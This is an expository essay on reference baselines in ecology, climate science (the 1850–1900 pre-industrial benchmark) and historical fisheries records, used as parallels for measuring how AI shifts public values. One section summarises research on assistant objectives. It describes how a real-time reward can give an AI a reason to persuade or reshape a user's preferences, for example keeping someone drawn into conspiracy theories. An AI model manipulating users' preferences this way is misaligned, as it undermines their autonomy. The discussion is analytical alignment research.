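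For protected types of habitat, the regulation accounts for past losses with a "favourable reference area", the smallest area that would keep the habitat viable in the long term. If the remaining area is smaller than this, governments have to re-establish the habitat on more land. A country can therefore meet the standard without restoring everything it has lost. A minority view would meet a similar standard if enough people still held it to pass it on to their children, even if fewer held it than in 2021.

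### When the comparison site has changed too

Ecologists seldom have surveys from before a forest was cleared, so they often compare farmland with the forest beside it and treat the difference as what the clearing destroyed. In *Shifting baselines increase the risk of misinterpreting biodiversity trends*, Dellavalle, Devenish and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works by surveying birds across five West African landscapes that ranged from forest to land converted to other uses.

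Small forests had already lost many forest-dependent birds, especially large and specialised species, so using a small forest for comparison understated the damage. The researchers found the steepest decline around medium-sized forests, even though the largest forests had the richest birdlife. This is probably because birds from the largest forests also turned up in the surrounding cleared land, making it look less damaged than it was. Dellavalle and colleagues suggest that surveys near large forests may need to extend well beyond this "shadow".

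A comparison group of people who don't use AI has the same two weaknesses. Like the small forests, these people may already have changed through contact with AI users. Their influence can also spread outwards, as the forest birds do, if contact with them keeps some users closer to older values.

Suppose AI would move a user's score on some value by 10 points if everyone around her used it too. Contact with non-users limits the change to 8 points, while the non-users' scores move by 3. Comparing the two groups would show a difference of 5 points, which is less than the users' actual change of 8. If everyone then started using AI, the change could reach 10 points, twice the difference between the groups.

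Bird studies can address spillover by using reference sites further away. For people, that means comparing whole towns, which differ in other ways too. A useful check would be to compare AI users with several groups that have different amounts of contact with them. If the gap between users and the comparison groups grows steadily as contact falls, even among otherwise similar people, that would be evidence of spillover.

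### Whose past counts

Choosing a reference state also means choosing whose experience to include. Alleway and colleagues argue that a baseline marks when conditions "start to matter", and can imply that earlier conditions do not. They cite the anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose, who wrote of a "Year Zero" in colonial thinking. Settlers treated the land as if its history began when they arrived, and so disregarded the people who had been looking after it.

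Colonial governments justified taking land by describing it as pristine, or its inhabitants as primitive, lazy or destructive. Alleway and colleagues call this the weaponisation of baselines. The idea that nature was healthiest before people touched it still has this effect, because it leaves Indigenous people out of the history of their homelands. In most cases, Alleway and colleagues write, biodiversity fell because colonisers seized and intensively exploited places that Indigenous communities had used sustainably.

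The objection is factual as well as moral. Many grassy clearings in forests exist because Indigenous people regularly burned them, and Europe's flower-rich hay meadows depend on traditional farming. If managers took "untouched" as their reference state and stopped these practices, trees would grow over the clearings and the species that live there would disappear. Under the 2019 restoration standards, many such landscapes count as native ecosystems and suitable references, and ending traditional management can itself count as degradation.

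Even a date that looks neutral can favour one version of history. By 1750, the default year for the Green Status, Spain had ruled central Mexico for more than two centuries. Using species' ranges from that year as the baseline would mean counting changes caused by the conquest as part of the original state. An earlier date would avoid this, but for many species the written records would be too sparse, and colonisers wrote most of those that exist.

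Oral knowledge can fill some of the gaps. IUCN accepts verbal records as evidence of where a species used to live. Mongabay describes a project in an elephant corridor in India, where a team decided what to plant with the help of local people's knowledge of 31 tree species and the best planting sites. David Bartholomew, a co-author of the new restoration standards, said that traditional knowledge adds an "understanding of what was there in the past". Kripal Singh, an ecologist who did not help write the standards, approves of the new edition but wants people in the Global South to have a larger part in shaping and testing the standards, as well as being consulted.

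A baseline for public values raises the same problem, because the record of what "the public" valued depends on whom researchers asked. The General Social Survey interviewed people only in English until 2006, so its older results omit many immigrants. A developer that treated those results as the values of Americans before AI would repeat the omission. Taking the year before chatbots as a Year Zero would also disregard every earlier influence on people's values. Researchers have to choose some baseline, but they can publish separate results for groups with different pasts and state who is missing.

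### The case against going back

Another criticism of historical targets is that some ecosystems can't return to them. Richard Hobbs and colleagues (2009) distinguished hybrid ecosystems from novel ones. A hybrid ecosystem mixes old and new features, and people could still restore it. In a novel ecosystem, new species or changes in soil, water or climate have pushed the place past a threshold where restoring it is no longer practical. Trying to recreate the past there may waste money that could protect other places and destroy a community of species that works well under the new conditions. Alleway and colleagues draw on this work when they warn that nostalgic memories may be a poor guide to the restoration that is most needed now.

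The main objection is that people can declare a change irreversible too early. A mining company saves money if regulators accept that the land it has damaged is now a novel ecosystem. The 2019 standards allow managers to choose a different native ecosystem as the reference when environmental change is insurmountable, for example where rising seas have made a freshwater marsh salty. But the standards also note that restoration has often succeeded where people had thought it impossible. Where there is doubt, they recommend trying restoration on a small area for long enough to find out.

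A social change can also remove the conditions that gave a value its meaning. People used to treat a long, well-written letter as evidence that the sender had made an effort. If AI writes most letters, length and polish no longer show this, and it would make little sense to judge people by whether they still admire such letters. They may care about effort as much as ever and look for it elsewhere, perhaps in a visit. A reference state for values should therefore describe what people cared about in terms that still apply when technology changes.

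A similar small trial could be run on values. A school that thinks its pupils can no longer do without AI could ask a few classes to stop using it for a term and see whether the pupils' earlier attitudes to writing and originality come back. If they do, the change was reversible. If they don't, a term may have been too short, or the attitudes may depend on what everyone else is doing.

### Which preferences an AI should serve

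A developer's choice of reference state determines what the AI system tries to do. Carroll and colleagues studied this choice for a single person whose preferences can change, including through the AI's influence. They compared eight possible objectives, each specifying whose judgement of the AI's actions should count.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Makes it worthwhile to change her into someone easier to please |
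| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any objections she had along the way |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can trap her in old preferences or leave her unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her do better than that, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
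| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no thought for the future | Some harmful influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to make the choice |
| ParetoUD | That of every version of the person the AI could bring about | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

Several of these objectives resemble an ecological reference state. Initial reward is like historical condition, and natural shifts reward is similar to the reference model in restoration. Privileged reward is closest to best attainable condition when the chosen preferences are those a person would have with her biases corrected. Real-time and final reward use no earlier state, so using them is like judging a stream by the expectations of whoever is looking at it.

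The choice of reference state can change what an AI assistant should do. Suppose a woman now rates some action by her assistant at −10. Without the assistant, she would have had a 40% chance of coming to rate it at +20, and otherwise her rating would have stayed the same. By her initial preferences, the action is worth −10, so the assistant should avoid it. By the natural course of her preferences, it is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = +2, so the assistant may take it. Under real-time reward, the action is worth +20 once the assistant has persuaded her to like it, so the assistant has a reason to persuade her if it can.

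Carroll and colleagues show that holding on to someone's initial preferences can fail in two ways, even though it seems the safest choice because the AI gains nothing by changing the standard. Their first example is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry, which changes his preferences as a side effect, and keeps him there even though he now rates every further step at −10.

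The second failure depends on when the developer measures the initial preferences. Suppose an AI system has led Bob to believe in conspiracy theories, and he now wants to see more of them. If the developer measures his preferences at that point, the policy that best satisfies them is to keep him as he is and draw him back if he ever loses interest. Asking him again periodically may not help, because he may repeat that he wants more. A developer who surveys a public that AI has already influenced could lock in that influence in the same way.

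The natural course of a person's preferences avoids some of these problems, and Carroll and colleagues use it to define influence. An AI influences someone if her preferences are likely to develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. Of the eight standards, this one is the most suitable for measuring AI's effect on public values because it separates that effect from other changes. It is less suitable as a target because people might have become more prejudiced or less well informed without AI, and an assistant required to keep them on that course could not help them do better.

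ParetoUD, one of the paper's proposals, is meant to allow good influence without deciding in advance what is good. The AI may follow a policy only if every version of the person that it could bring about would find the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that can't be improved on for some versions without making the result worse for others. A tutor who makes a pupil better at mathematics might pass. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because the man he was and the believer he could become want opposite things. Applied to a whole society, the rule would probably block any AI that affected values on which people disagree.

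Carroll and colleagues also show that data about preferences can't settle the choice. They retell Bob's example without changing the mathematics, and in some versions the influence seems desirable. Bob could, say, begin as a believer in conspiracy theories and learn from the AI to check his sources. Whether a change in values is an improvement depends on what the values are and how people came to hold them.

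They suggest that their framework could be extended to a group's combined preferences. The baseline in which the AI does nothing would then be harder to define than it is for one person, because if a whole country had done without AI, its schools, employers and media would have developed differently too. Researchers would have to specify how much of AI's effect on these institutions to undo before they could estimate what people would have valued.

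## Fixing a benchmark date: the pre-industrial temperature

People who agree on what to measure may still disagree about when the comparison should start. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments pledged to keep global warming well below 2°C above "pre-industrial levels", and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. They did not say which years counted as pre-industrial. Most scientists now measure warming from the 1850–1900 average, although British factories had been burning coal for decades by then.

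### How 1850 became the starting point

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, dates the start of large-scale industry to around 1750. *How well can we quantify when 1.5°C … has been exceeded?* (Thorne, Nicklas and colleagues, 2026) explains that since 2007, IPCC reports have measured the causes of warming, such as the build-up of greenhouse gases, from 1750, but the warming itself from 1850–1900. The panel's 2021 report defines "pre-industrial" as the centuries before about 1750 and uses 1850–1900 to approximate their temperature.

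The later date is a practical choice, because most global temperature records start between 1850 and 1880. Earlier measurements of the sea surface and of land in the Southern Hemisphere are too scarce. In Mooney's *New data raises questions about how much the Earth has warmed* (2025), Colin Morice of Britain's Met Office says that 1850 "is not the start of industrialization".

In 2013, government delegates approving an IPCC report line by line could not agree that 1850–1900 represented pre-industrial levels, so the final text gave the dates and dropped the word "pre-industrial". The climate scientist Tim Osborn, who attended the session, recalled the dispute in a comment on Climate Lab Book's *Defining ‘pre-industrial’*. He was called to the podium to say how much the 1850–1900 temperature differed from the pre-industrial one, and he couldn't answer on the spot.

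The 2015 Paris Agreement set its temperature goal relative to "pre-industrial levels" without giving dates for the pre-industrial period. Thorne and colleagues suggest that this kind of ambiguity may have helped every country accept the goal.

### The missing tenth of a degree

In 2021, the IPCC estimated that the world had warmed by about 0.1°C between 1750 and 1850–1900. The range was −0.1 to 0.3°C, so the world may have cooled slightly. The panel had medium confidence that humans likely contributed between 0.0 and 0.2°C of warming.

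A tenth of a degree is small compared with total warming, but it matters when warming is close to a limit. Thorne and colleagues estimate that long-term warming had reached 1.40°C above 1850–1900 by the end of 2024, with a range of 1.23 to 1.58°C. The central estimate would be about 1.50°C if measured from 1750.

The GloSAT project set out to extend the temperature record to the years before 1850. *An observational record of global gridded near-surface air temperature change* (Morice, Berry and colleagues, 2025) uses air temperatures above the sea instead of water temperatures, because early ships' crews measured the air more often. Crews of the British East India Company, for example, often took readings on their voyages to India and China.

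These readings needed correction. Sunlight heated the ships, which warmed the air around the thermometers. As ships grew taller over the centuries, crews took readings higher up, where the air is usually cooler. On land, many early thermometers had less protection from the sun than modern ones. Morice and colleagues adjusted for these biases and produced a record that starts in 1781 for land and in 1784 for land and sea combined.

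The new record shows that the decades before 1850 were cooler than 1850–1900, but not by exactly how much. Most weather stations were in Europe or on the east coast of North America, and few ships crossed the Pacific. Thorne and colleagues put the uncertainty for a single year between 1800 and 1850 at about 0.6°C, six times the difference scientists want to measure. Averaging over fifty years reduces random errors but can't remove an error that recurs every year, such as one caused by the lack of data from the Pacific.

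Volcanoes also make the early 1800s a poor reference. An eruption at an unknown location in 1808, the eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, and several more in the 1820s and 1830s cooled the planet by adding particles to the upper atmosphere that blocked sunlight. If scientists used those decades as a baseline, they would count the natural recovery from the eruptions as part of the warming since pre-industrial times. Starting in the 1780s doesn't solve the problem, because Laki erupted in Iceland in 1783. The GloSAT record probably exaggerates Laki's effect on global temperature because of where the available thermometers were.

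To separate human from volcanic contributions, a team led by Andrew Ballinger compared the GloSAT record with climate simulations that started in 1750 instead of the usual 1850. Mooney reports that the team estimated people caused 0.09°C of warming between 1750 and 1850, near the middle of the IPCC's range.

In 2017, Ed Hawkins and colleagues proposed using 1720–1800 as the baseline, because the sun and volcanoes were about as active then as they are now. Few temperature records go back that far, so they relied on long series from England, the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe, and on estimates of past greenhouse gases, solar activity and eruptions. They found that 1850–1900 was about 0.05°C warmer than their baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant.

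Some readers of Climate Lab Book objected that scientists had no right to define a baseline after governments had signed the agreement. Hawkins replied that his team was not telling governments how to interpret the agreement. The team had suggested that governments stop using "pre-industrial" and restate their limits relative to a modern period.

### The case for an imperfect baseline

Thorne and colleagues concede that 1850–1900 probably does not represent true pre-industrial conditions. They would keep it for now, because an earlier baseline would add about 0.1°C to the estimate of warming but even more to the uncertainty. They would consider changing it if knowledge of the earlier climate improves enough. The journal *Earth System Science Data* posted their paper as a preprint in January 2026 and received favourable reviews in July, but no final version had appeared by early December.

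One reviewer, Aurélien Ribes, called this argument "fragile" in his *Review of the manuscript by P. W. Thorne, J. M. Nicklas, and co-authors* (2026). The Paris Agreement refers to pre-industrial levels and does not mention choosing a period for its low uncertainty. He added that if better records justify a later baseline, some governments could argue for 1900–1950, which has even better records.

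Ribes interpreted the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Here, bias is how far a period's true temperature differs from the pre-industrial one, and variance reflects how uncertain the measurements of that period are. The typical total error is √(bias² + random error²). Some invented figures show how the trade-off works:

| Reference period | Bias | Random error | Typical total error |
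|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1750 | 0 | 0.15°C | 0.15°C |
| 1850–1900 | 0.10°C | 0.06°C | 0.12°C |
| 1900–1950 | 0.25°C | 0.04°C | 0.25°C |

With these figures, 1850–1900 is the best choice. But if better records cut the random error for 1750 to 0.10°C, the earlier period would be better. Ribes asked in what sense 1850–1900 was the best compromise, and suggested that scientists could combine thermometer readings with proxy records to reach further back. Still, a bias matters less once scientists have estimated and published it, since anyone who needs the full figure can add the missing tenth of a degree.

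Andrew Jarvis and Piers Forster (2024) proposed a way to estimate pre-industrial temperature despite the shortage of early thermometer readings. Global temperature has risen almost in a straight line with the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and air trapped in polar ice preserves a much longer record of carbon dioxide, so they used this relationship to estimate warming since before 1700. For example, if temperature rises by 0.01°C for each extra part per million of carbon dioxide, and the concentration was 10 parts per million higher in 1850–1900 than before 1700, then 1850–1900 would have been 0.1°C warmer than the earlier period. Forster told Mooney that looking further back adds between 0.1 and 0.2°C to the total warming caused by human activity.

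This method doesn't require thermometers in the Pacific, and Thorne and colleagues think it may reduce the uncertainty. But it assumes that the relationship was the same before 1850, when clearing land was a larger part of human influence than burning coal. Kilgour and Stanfield's warning about predicting stream conditions outside the range of the data applies here too, though the extrapolation is short because greenhouse gases rose by only 2.5% between 1750 and 1850.

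### Revising the past without moving the harm

Scientists usually estimate the effects of warming relative to a recent, well-measured period, such as 1981–2010, which has served as one of the World Meteorological Organization's 30-year normals. Thorne and colleagues give the example of an impact expected when the world is 0.90°C warmer than it was in 1981–2010. To express this relative to 1850–1900, they add the warming between the two periods, but estimates of that warming differ between two versions of HadCRUT, a British temperature dataset.

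| Dataset | Warming from 1850–1900 to 1981–2010 | Further warming before the impact | Impact relative to 1850–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT4 (older) | 0.60°C | 0.90°C | 1.50°C |
| HadCRUT5 (newer) | 0.71°C | 0.90°C | 1.61°C |

The impact occurs at the same actual temperature in both rows; only its label differs. Suppose the world is now 0.70°C warmer than in 1981–2010 and is warming by 0.27°C a decade. The impact is then 0.20°C away, or about seven years, in either dataset. But total warming since 1850–1900 is 1.30°C in the older dataset and 1.41°C in the newer one. The world would therefore reach 1.5°C in about seven years according to the older dataset and in about three according to the newer one.

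By contrast, if a correction showed that the world had warmed by 0.80°C since 1981–2010 instead of 0.70°C, the impact really would be closer.

Thorne and colleagues call it a "misconception" that a larger estimate of past warming brings future impacts closer. In the online discussion of their preprint, Gareth Jones called this unfair. As long as scientists link impacts to "1.5°C", he wrote, people will naturally take that to mean 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. He recommended stating the temperature relative to the recent period.

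The revision also raises the legal question of what governments agreed to in 2015. Thorne and colleagues describe two opposite interpretations. If the limit follows the best current science, it is 1.5°C of warming by the newest data, which in their example is 0.79°C above the 1981–2010 average. If governments fixed the limit according to what scientists knew in 2015, it remains 0.90°C above that average, even if estimates of nineteenth-century temperatures change. In 2021 the IPCC partly followed the first interpretation, updating its estimate of warming since 1850–1900 but leaving out any earlier warming.

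Estimates of the pre-industrial baseline are still changing. RealClimate (2025) calculated that including a newer dataset, DCENT, would raise the estimated warming between 1850–1900 and 1991–2020 from 0.88°C to 0.92°C. Thorne and colleagues point out that governments could agree to check the Paris goal using a smaller limit on warming since a recent period, such as 1981–2010. This would cut the uncertainty to about a fifth of its current size, but the new figure would no longer match the familiar one for total warming.

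Estimates of harm have changed more than the baseline has. Between its fifth and sixth assessments, the IPCC raised its estimate of past warming by 0.08°C. That change alone would have moved the impacts expected at 1.5°C to 1.58°C. But the panel also concluded that the level of risk from extreme weather it had expected at 1.5°C would occur at about 1.2°C.

Thorne and colleagues argue that if the purpose of the Paris goal is to avoid unacceptable risks, following the latest science would mean tightening the limit. Annika Högner and two colleagues replied in the online discussion that new findings about risk don't show how to treat new findings about past temperatures. They also suggested tracking warming since 2015, when governments made their commitment.

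### When did AI start to influence values?

The climate papers do not discuss public values, so the parallels below are inferences. A 2021 survey can serve as a baseline for the influence of chatbots, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It is too late for the influence of AI in general, because algorithms chose much of what people saw long before ChatGPT. Facebook, for example, introduced its News Feed in 2006. Researchers therefore have to say which influence they mean before they choose a date.

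Human influence on temperature began before good records did, but for some values, good records began before the influence being studied. The General Social Survey has asked Americans certain questions since the 1970s, so researchers could compare today's answers with those from 2004, before Facebook's feed existed. An earlier baseline would, however, include more unrelated events in the comparison, such as the financial crisis of 2008. For newer questions, such as whether it is acceptable to send a condolence letter written by AI, there may be no survey from before chatbots. The earliest good survey would then have to serve as the baseline, as 1850–1900 does for temperature.

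In either case, researchers can follow the IPCC's example by defining the state they want to measure, naming the period that stands in for it, and estimating the gap between the two. Suppose they estimate that AI has moved agreement with a statement by 7 ± 3 percentage points since 2021, and that feeds had already moved it by 4 ± 4 points in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the total is 11 ± 5 points, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. Publishing both estimates along with the total would show that most of the uncertainty comes from the earlier period, and that AI, through feeds, had already influenced the public before 2021.

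The pandemic may make 2021 a poor baseline, much as volcanic eruptions rule out the early 1800s. If values shifted during the pandemic, their later return to normal could look like an effect of chatbots. The General Social Survey also moved mostly online that year, and people may answer differently online than they would to an interviewer. Averaging several surveys would reduce the effect of one unusual year, but a lasting change in method needs its own correction, like the one made to temperature records as ships grew taller.

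A single benchmark date is also harder to set for AI than for the climate. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere within a few years, whereas AI reaches people at very different times. A teenager may have grown up with algorithmic feeds, while her grandfather first used any AI system in 2026. Researchers could measure each person's change from the time of first exposure, but only if they had surveyed that person beforehand.

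The HadCRUT example also suggests setting a threshold for action at a fixed level, rather than at a set distance below a baseline that may be revised. Suppose hospitals run short of donated blood whenever fewer than 45% of adults say they have a duty to help strangers. A survey puts the 2021 figure at 60%, so a government promises to act if it falls by 15 points. Researchers later discover that the survey missed many people who felt no such duty, and correct the 2021 figure to 57%. The shortage still begins below 45%, but the government now has to act only at 42%, when hospitals have already run short.

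A government that set its threshold at 45% from the start would avoid this error. It should still keep the 2021 figure to measure how much people's values have already changed, because the threshold only shows when harm begins. For most values, though, nobody has measured a link to a harm as definite as a shortage of blood. Where researchers find such a link, they may have to revise the threshold as they learn more, as the IPCC revised its estimates of risk.

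## Reconstructing a state that nobody measured

For most of history, nobody counted fish or asked the public what it valued, so researchers who want an early baseline have to reconstruct it. Pauly complained in 1995 that the big changes had happened long ago and that scientists had only anecdotes about them. According to Undark's *Looking More Deeply Into the Past to Gauge the Planet’s Future* (2020), ecologists who study the past have since replied that they have far more evidence, from fossils to explorers' journals, although doubts about old data still discourage its use.

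Old sources have changed what conservationists aim for. European flat oysters had been scarce for so long that conservationists thought the species had always lived scattered over the seabed. *Bones, shells and baselines* (Roberts, Thurstan and Scourse, 2025) explains that historical research showed the oysters once built reefs. A reconstruction of the Dogger Bank's past wildlife also helped conservation groups win a ban on bottom trawling there in 2022.

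### From anecdote to estimate

Researchers first have to say what they are reconstructing. *Unshifting the baseline* (Rodrigues, Monsarrat and colleagues, 2019) defines the baseline as the population that would exist today if people had never affected it, much like the reference model in restoration. An old date is therefore only a means of estimating that population. *Figuring out the total human impacts on biodiversity* (Ruiz Leotaud, 2019) gives two examples. For the Gulf grouper, researchers used the 1940s, before industrial fishing began, and relied on historical records and interviews with old fishers. For bowhead whales in the Barents Sea, they went back 400 years.

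Where old records are missing, researchers can look at a place where the species is still fairly intact, or infer its past from that of a better-known species. They then put each population into one of 11 categories based on how far it has departed from the baseline. Broad categories suit poor data because a researcher may be sure that a population declined severely without knowing whether it fell by 80% or 90%.

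Any single source can mislead. In 1620 John Mason, a colonial governor in Newfoundland, wrote that the cod near the shore were so thick that his men could hardly row through them. Roberts and colleagues think the passage reads like first-hand experience, but they warn that writers sometimes recorded only exceptional sights, or exaggerated to attract settlers and investors, as a governor had an obvious reason to do.

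Physical remains avoid that problem but have others. A huge heap of discarded shells might mean that shellfish were abundant, or that people ate a few every day for thousands of years. To tell which, archaeologists have to date the layers. One team working in Saudi Arabia used seasonal chemical changes in the shells to estimate that people there ate about 400 a day.

Researchers also have to correct for fishing effort. Suppose 50 boats landed 1,000 tonnes of cod at a port in 1880, and 200 boats landed the same amount in 1930. The catch per boat fell from 20 tonnes to 5. If each boat in 1930 could also fish twice as much water, the figure to compare with the 20 tonnes from 1880 is 2.5 tonnes.

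The historian Matthew McKenzie recommends using several lines of evidence while keeping the limits of each in mind, according to UConn Today's *Historical Sources Offer Clues for Conservation*. Agreement is most convincing when the sources would go wrong for different reasons. A merchant's accounts and a heap of fish bones, for example, corroborate each other better than two travellers repeating the same story. Pooley (2018), in *Descent with modification*, complains that scientists often add anecdotes to tree-ring or pollen data in "methodologically lax ways".

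Sometimes the evidence conflicts and researchers can't resolve it. Some modern ecological models imply that the sea could not have supported the abundance in old descriptions. The writers may have exaggerated or visited unusually rich places, or the sea may have been more productive before people destroyed habitats such as oyster reefs. An estimate of past abundance has to be wide enough to cover what each explanation would imply, unless researchers can rule that explanation out.

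### Trophy fish in Key West

Loren McClenachan found hundreds of old fishing photographs in a public library in Key West, Florida, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Historical Photographs Expose Decline in Florida's Reef Fish, New Scripps Study Finds*. The photographs show charter boat passengers posing beside a board hung with the day's largest fish. For *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys* (2009), she measured 865 fish in photographs from 1956 to 1985 and 410 in photographs she took in 2007.

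The comparison works only if both sets of photographs sample the same thing. The same two companies had run the trips throughout, usually to reefs within an hour of the dock, and the captains chose where to fish. The boards were still the same height, so McClenachan could use them for scale, adjusting for photographs taken at an angle. She estimated the dates of undated photographs from the name of the boat.

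Between the late 1950s and 2007, the average trophy fish fell from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg and from 92 cm to 42 cm, mostly because the species being caught changed. Large groupers made up a quarter of the fish and two-thirds of their weight at the start, but by 2007, 72% of the trophies were snappers. Sharks were the only group that clearly got smaller, from 195 cm to 91 cm. The groupers on display were also smaller, but only because the law now protected the two largest species. The overall decline was still significant when McClenachan left out all protected species. American support for laws against interracial marriage fell in much the same way, as younger adults replaced older ones.

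The photographs are better evidence of how fish size changed than of how large a typical fish was. Crews displayed only the largest fish, so 19.9 kg was never the weight of a typical fish on the reef. The trend is still sound if crews kept choosing fish in the same way. *So Long and Thanks for All the Fish* compares a length of 115 cm, estimated from old photographs of Galápagos grouper, with 79 cm for the largest fish in the researchers' 2012 catch. That comparison is less secure because nobody knew whether the photographers had favoured trophies or left them out.

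Even the 1950s reef was a late baseline, because commercial crews had fished its large groupers since at least the 1880s and had depleted its sharks in the 1930s and 1940s. Anglers seem to have adjusted to the decline. After inflation, the price of a trip hardly changed in fifty years, and passenger numbers held steady from the 1980s, although trophies had shrunk to about a ninth of their earlier weight. McClenachan interprets this as a shifted baseline, though some customers may have been paying mainly for a day at sea.

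### Eight centuries of snapper

A fish's ear bones grow in layers, and each layer keeps chemical traces of the water the fish was in at the time. Barium, for example, is more concentrated in estuaries than in the open sea. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* (Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues, 2025) used these traces to find out where New Zealand snapper had lived when young. The study analysed 63 ear bones from old Māori refuse heaps, 20 from a 1975 survey of commercial catches and 130 from recent recreational catches.

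A laser sampled each bone from its core, which forms first, towards its edge. Because fish grow at different speeds, the researchers used an algorithm that stretches and compresses the chemical profiles until similar patterns line up. They then sorted the fish into two groups. Fish in one group had a barium peak early in life, a sign that they had grown up in an estuary.

| Period | Fish | Share in the group with an early barium peak |
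|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 15 | 80% |
| 15th century | 43 | 95% |
| 17th–18th centuries | 5 | 100% |
| 1975 | 20 | 50% |
| 2016–2020 | 130 | 30% |

Lilkendey and colleagues conclude that young snapper have largely abandoned the estuaries, probably because sediment from cleared land filled them, and they call New Zealand's industrial revolution the tipping point. The shift looks large, but its date is uncertain. They had only five samples from the 17th and 18th centuries, and none from between then and 1975. If the share of snapper in the older group had already dropped to 70% when those five fish lived, all five would still have fallen into that group about one time in six.

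The two groups also overlap heavily, with a separation score of 0.053 on a scale from −1 to 1, where values near zero mean the groups are barely distinct. Māori fishers may have worked closer to estuaries than modern anglers do, which would exaggerate the change. The bones also show only where snapper lived, so they can't be used to estimate how many there were.

### A survey that began late

Since 1971, Canadian government scientists have trawled the southern Gulf of St Lawrence every September. Burbank, Rolland and colleagues analysed 51 years of results, covering 122 kinds of fish and crustaceans, in *Substantial loss of trawlable biomass and lack of recovery* (2025). The average catch of fish was 284 kg per tow from 1974 to 1991, dropped to 162 kg in 1992, and then declined slowly to an average of about 110 kg. The number of fish per tow stayed roughly level until 2009, so the typical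 fish had become smaller.

When the survey changed ships or nets, scientists fished with the old and new equipment side by side and compared the catches to adjust the figures. If a new net catches 125 kg where the old one catches 100 kg, multiplying the old results by 1.25 makes them comparable with the new ones.

No adjustment can supply data from before 1971, and commercial fleets had already changed the ecosystem by then, as Burbank and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who started in 1992 would see a fall of about a third, from 162 to 110 kg. Measured against 1974–1991, the fall is 61%. If the unfished gulf had held twice as much as in 1974–1991, which is only a guess, the fall would be 81%. Without other evidence of what came before the survey, even a long and careful one therefore gives only a minimum for the total loss.

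### Which species and seas have a history

del Valle, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of global historical marine ecology*, examined 543 studies that used archives, interviews or museum specimens to trace changes in the sea. Documents were the main source in 68% of them and interviews in 7%, while 23% combined different kinds of source. Combining sources is therefore still less common than the advice to do so might suggest.

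The studies also depend on surviving records, and people kept records of what they could sell. Fish were the subject of 41% of the studies, and Atlantic cod appeared in 16% of those on bony fish. Nearly as many studies covered the waters off California as covered the whole Indian Ocean. Three-quarters of the lead authors worked in North America or Europe, partly because European institutions still hold many documents and specimens that colonisers took from elsewhere.

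Studies that found only a decline used data going back to 1873 on average, compared with 1942 for those that found only an increase. del Valle and colleagues take this as evidence that short records hide losses. That is plausible, since a turtle population can look healthy in a record that begins after hunters nearly wiped it out. But only 16 studies found just an increase, and researchers may search hardest for old data on species they already believe have declined. Old records can also correct the opposite mistake of missing an increase. *Historical ecology reveals the “surprising” direction and extent of shifting baselines*, a 2024 study of the Florida manatee, notes that some baselines have shifted the other way.

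### Repeated survey questions

Shifting baselines "have yet to be formalized as a cultural evolutionary phenomenon", according to *Evolution and sustainability*, so applying these methods to values is an inference. The closest equivalents to the trawl survey are the General Social Survey, which has been conducted in the United States since 1972, and the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and now covers much of the world. People recall their past opinions poorly, so interviewing them later cannot replace these old answers.

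Changing a survey question's wording is like changing nets. In the 1980s, the General Social Survey asked some people whether the country spent too little on "welfare" and others whether it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Tom Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, found that support for more spending averaged about 39 points higher with the second wording. If the survey had switched from the first wording to the second, Americans would have suddenly seemed far more generous. Because random groups answered each version in the same years, researchers could measure the effect of the wording, as the Canadian scientists did with their ships.

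Words that stay the same while their meaning changes are harder to correct for. *Shifting headlines* found that news reports still use superlatives for fish that are a fraction of the size they used to be. Survey questions have the same weakness. Both surveys ask whether "most people can be trusted", and Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) found that respondents in some countries, notably in East Asia, had a narrower circle of people in mind than respondents elsewhere. If that circle changed within one country, trust could appear to rise or fall when only the meaning of "most people" had changed. Asking respondents each time whom they had in mind would reveal this.

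### Laws, letters and books

For earlier periods, or for questions that no pollster asked, researchers need proxy records. Laws are precisely dated and well preserved, but they can outlast the values behind them. The US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, yet Alabama kept one in its constitution until 2000, when about 40% of voters still opposed removing it. A researcher relying only on the constitution's text would have misjudged majority opinion in 1999 and, after the repeal, missed the large minority who opposed it.

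Letters can show how people justified a choice to someone they knew, and books show what publishers thought would sell. Counts from either source need to be corrected for effort, meaning the amount of text searched. Suppose a collection has 10,000 books from 1900, of which 200 praise obedience in children, and 30,000 from 1950, of which 300 do. The count has risen by half, but the share has dropped from 2% to 1%. Even the share may mislead if clergymen wrote many of the earlier books and psychologists wrote most of the later ones.

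| Source | Whose values it is most likely to miss |
|---|---|
| General Social Survey | People in prisons and nursing homes; before 2006, people who could not be interviewed in English |
| World Values Survey | In its first round, most of Africa and Asia |
| Laws | People without a vote or influence over lawmakers |
| Letters | People who could not write, or whose families kept nothing |
| Books | People whom publishers ignored |
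| Social media posts | People who read but seldom post |

Comparing sources helps only if they leave out different people. In the nineteenth century, laws, letters and books all over-represented educated men, so agreement among them may show only what educated men thought. Court testimony, songs and recorded oral histories can add other people's views, though officials or collectors usually decided what to write down.

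A researcher can also test a proxy on years when surveys exist. If the share of books praising obedience had followed the survey answers from 1972 to 2020, it would be a more credible guide to attitudes in 1930. It could still be wrong about 1930, because the book trade and its readers were different then.

### Language models trained on old text

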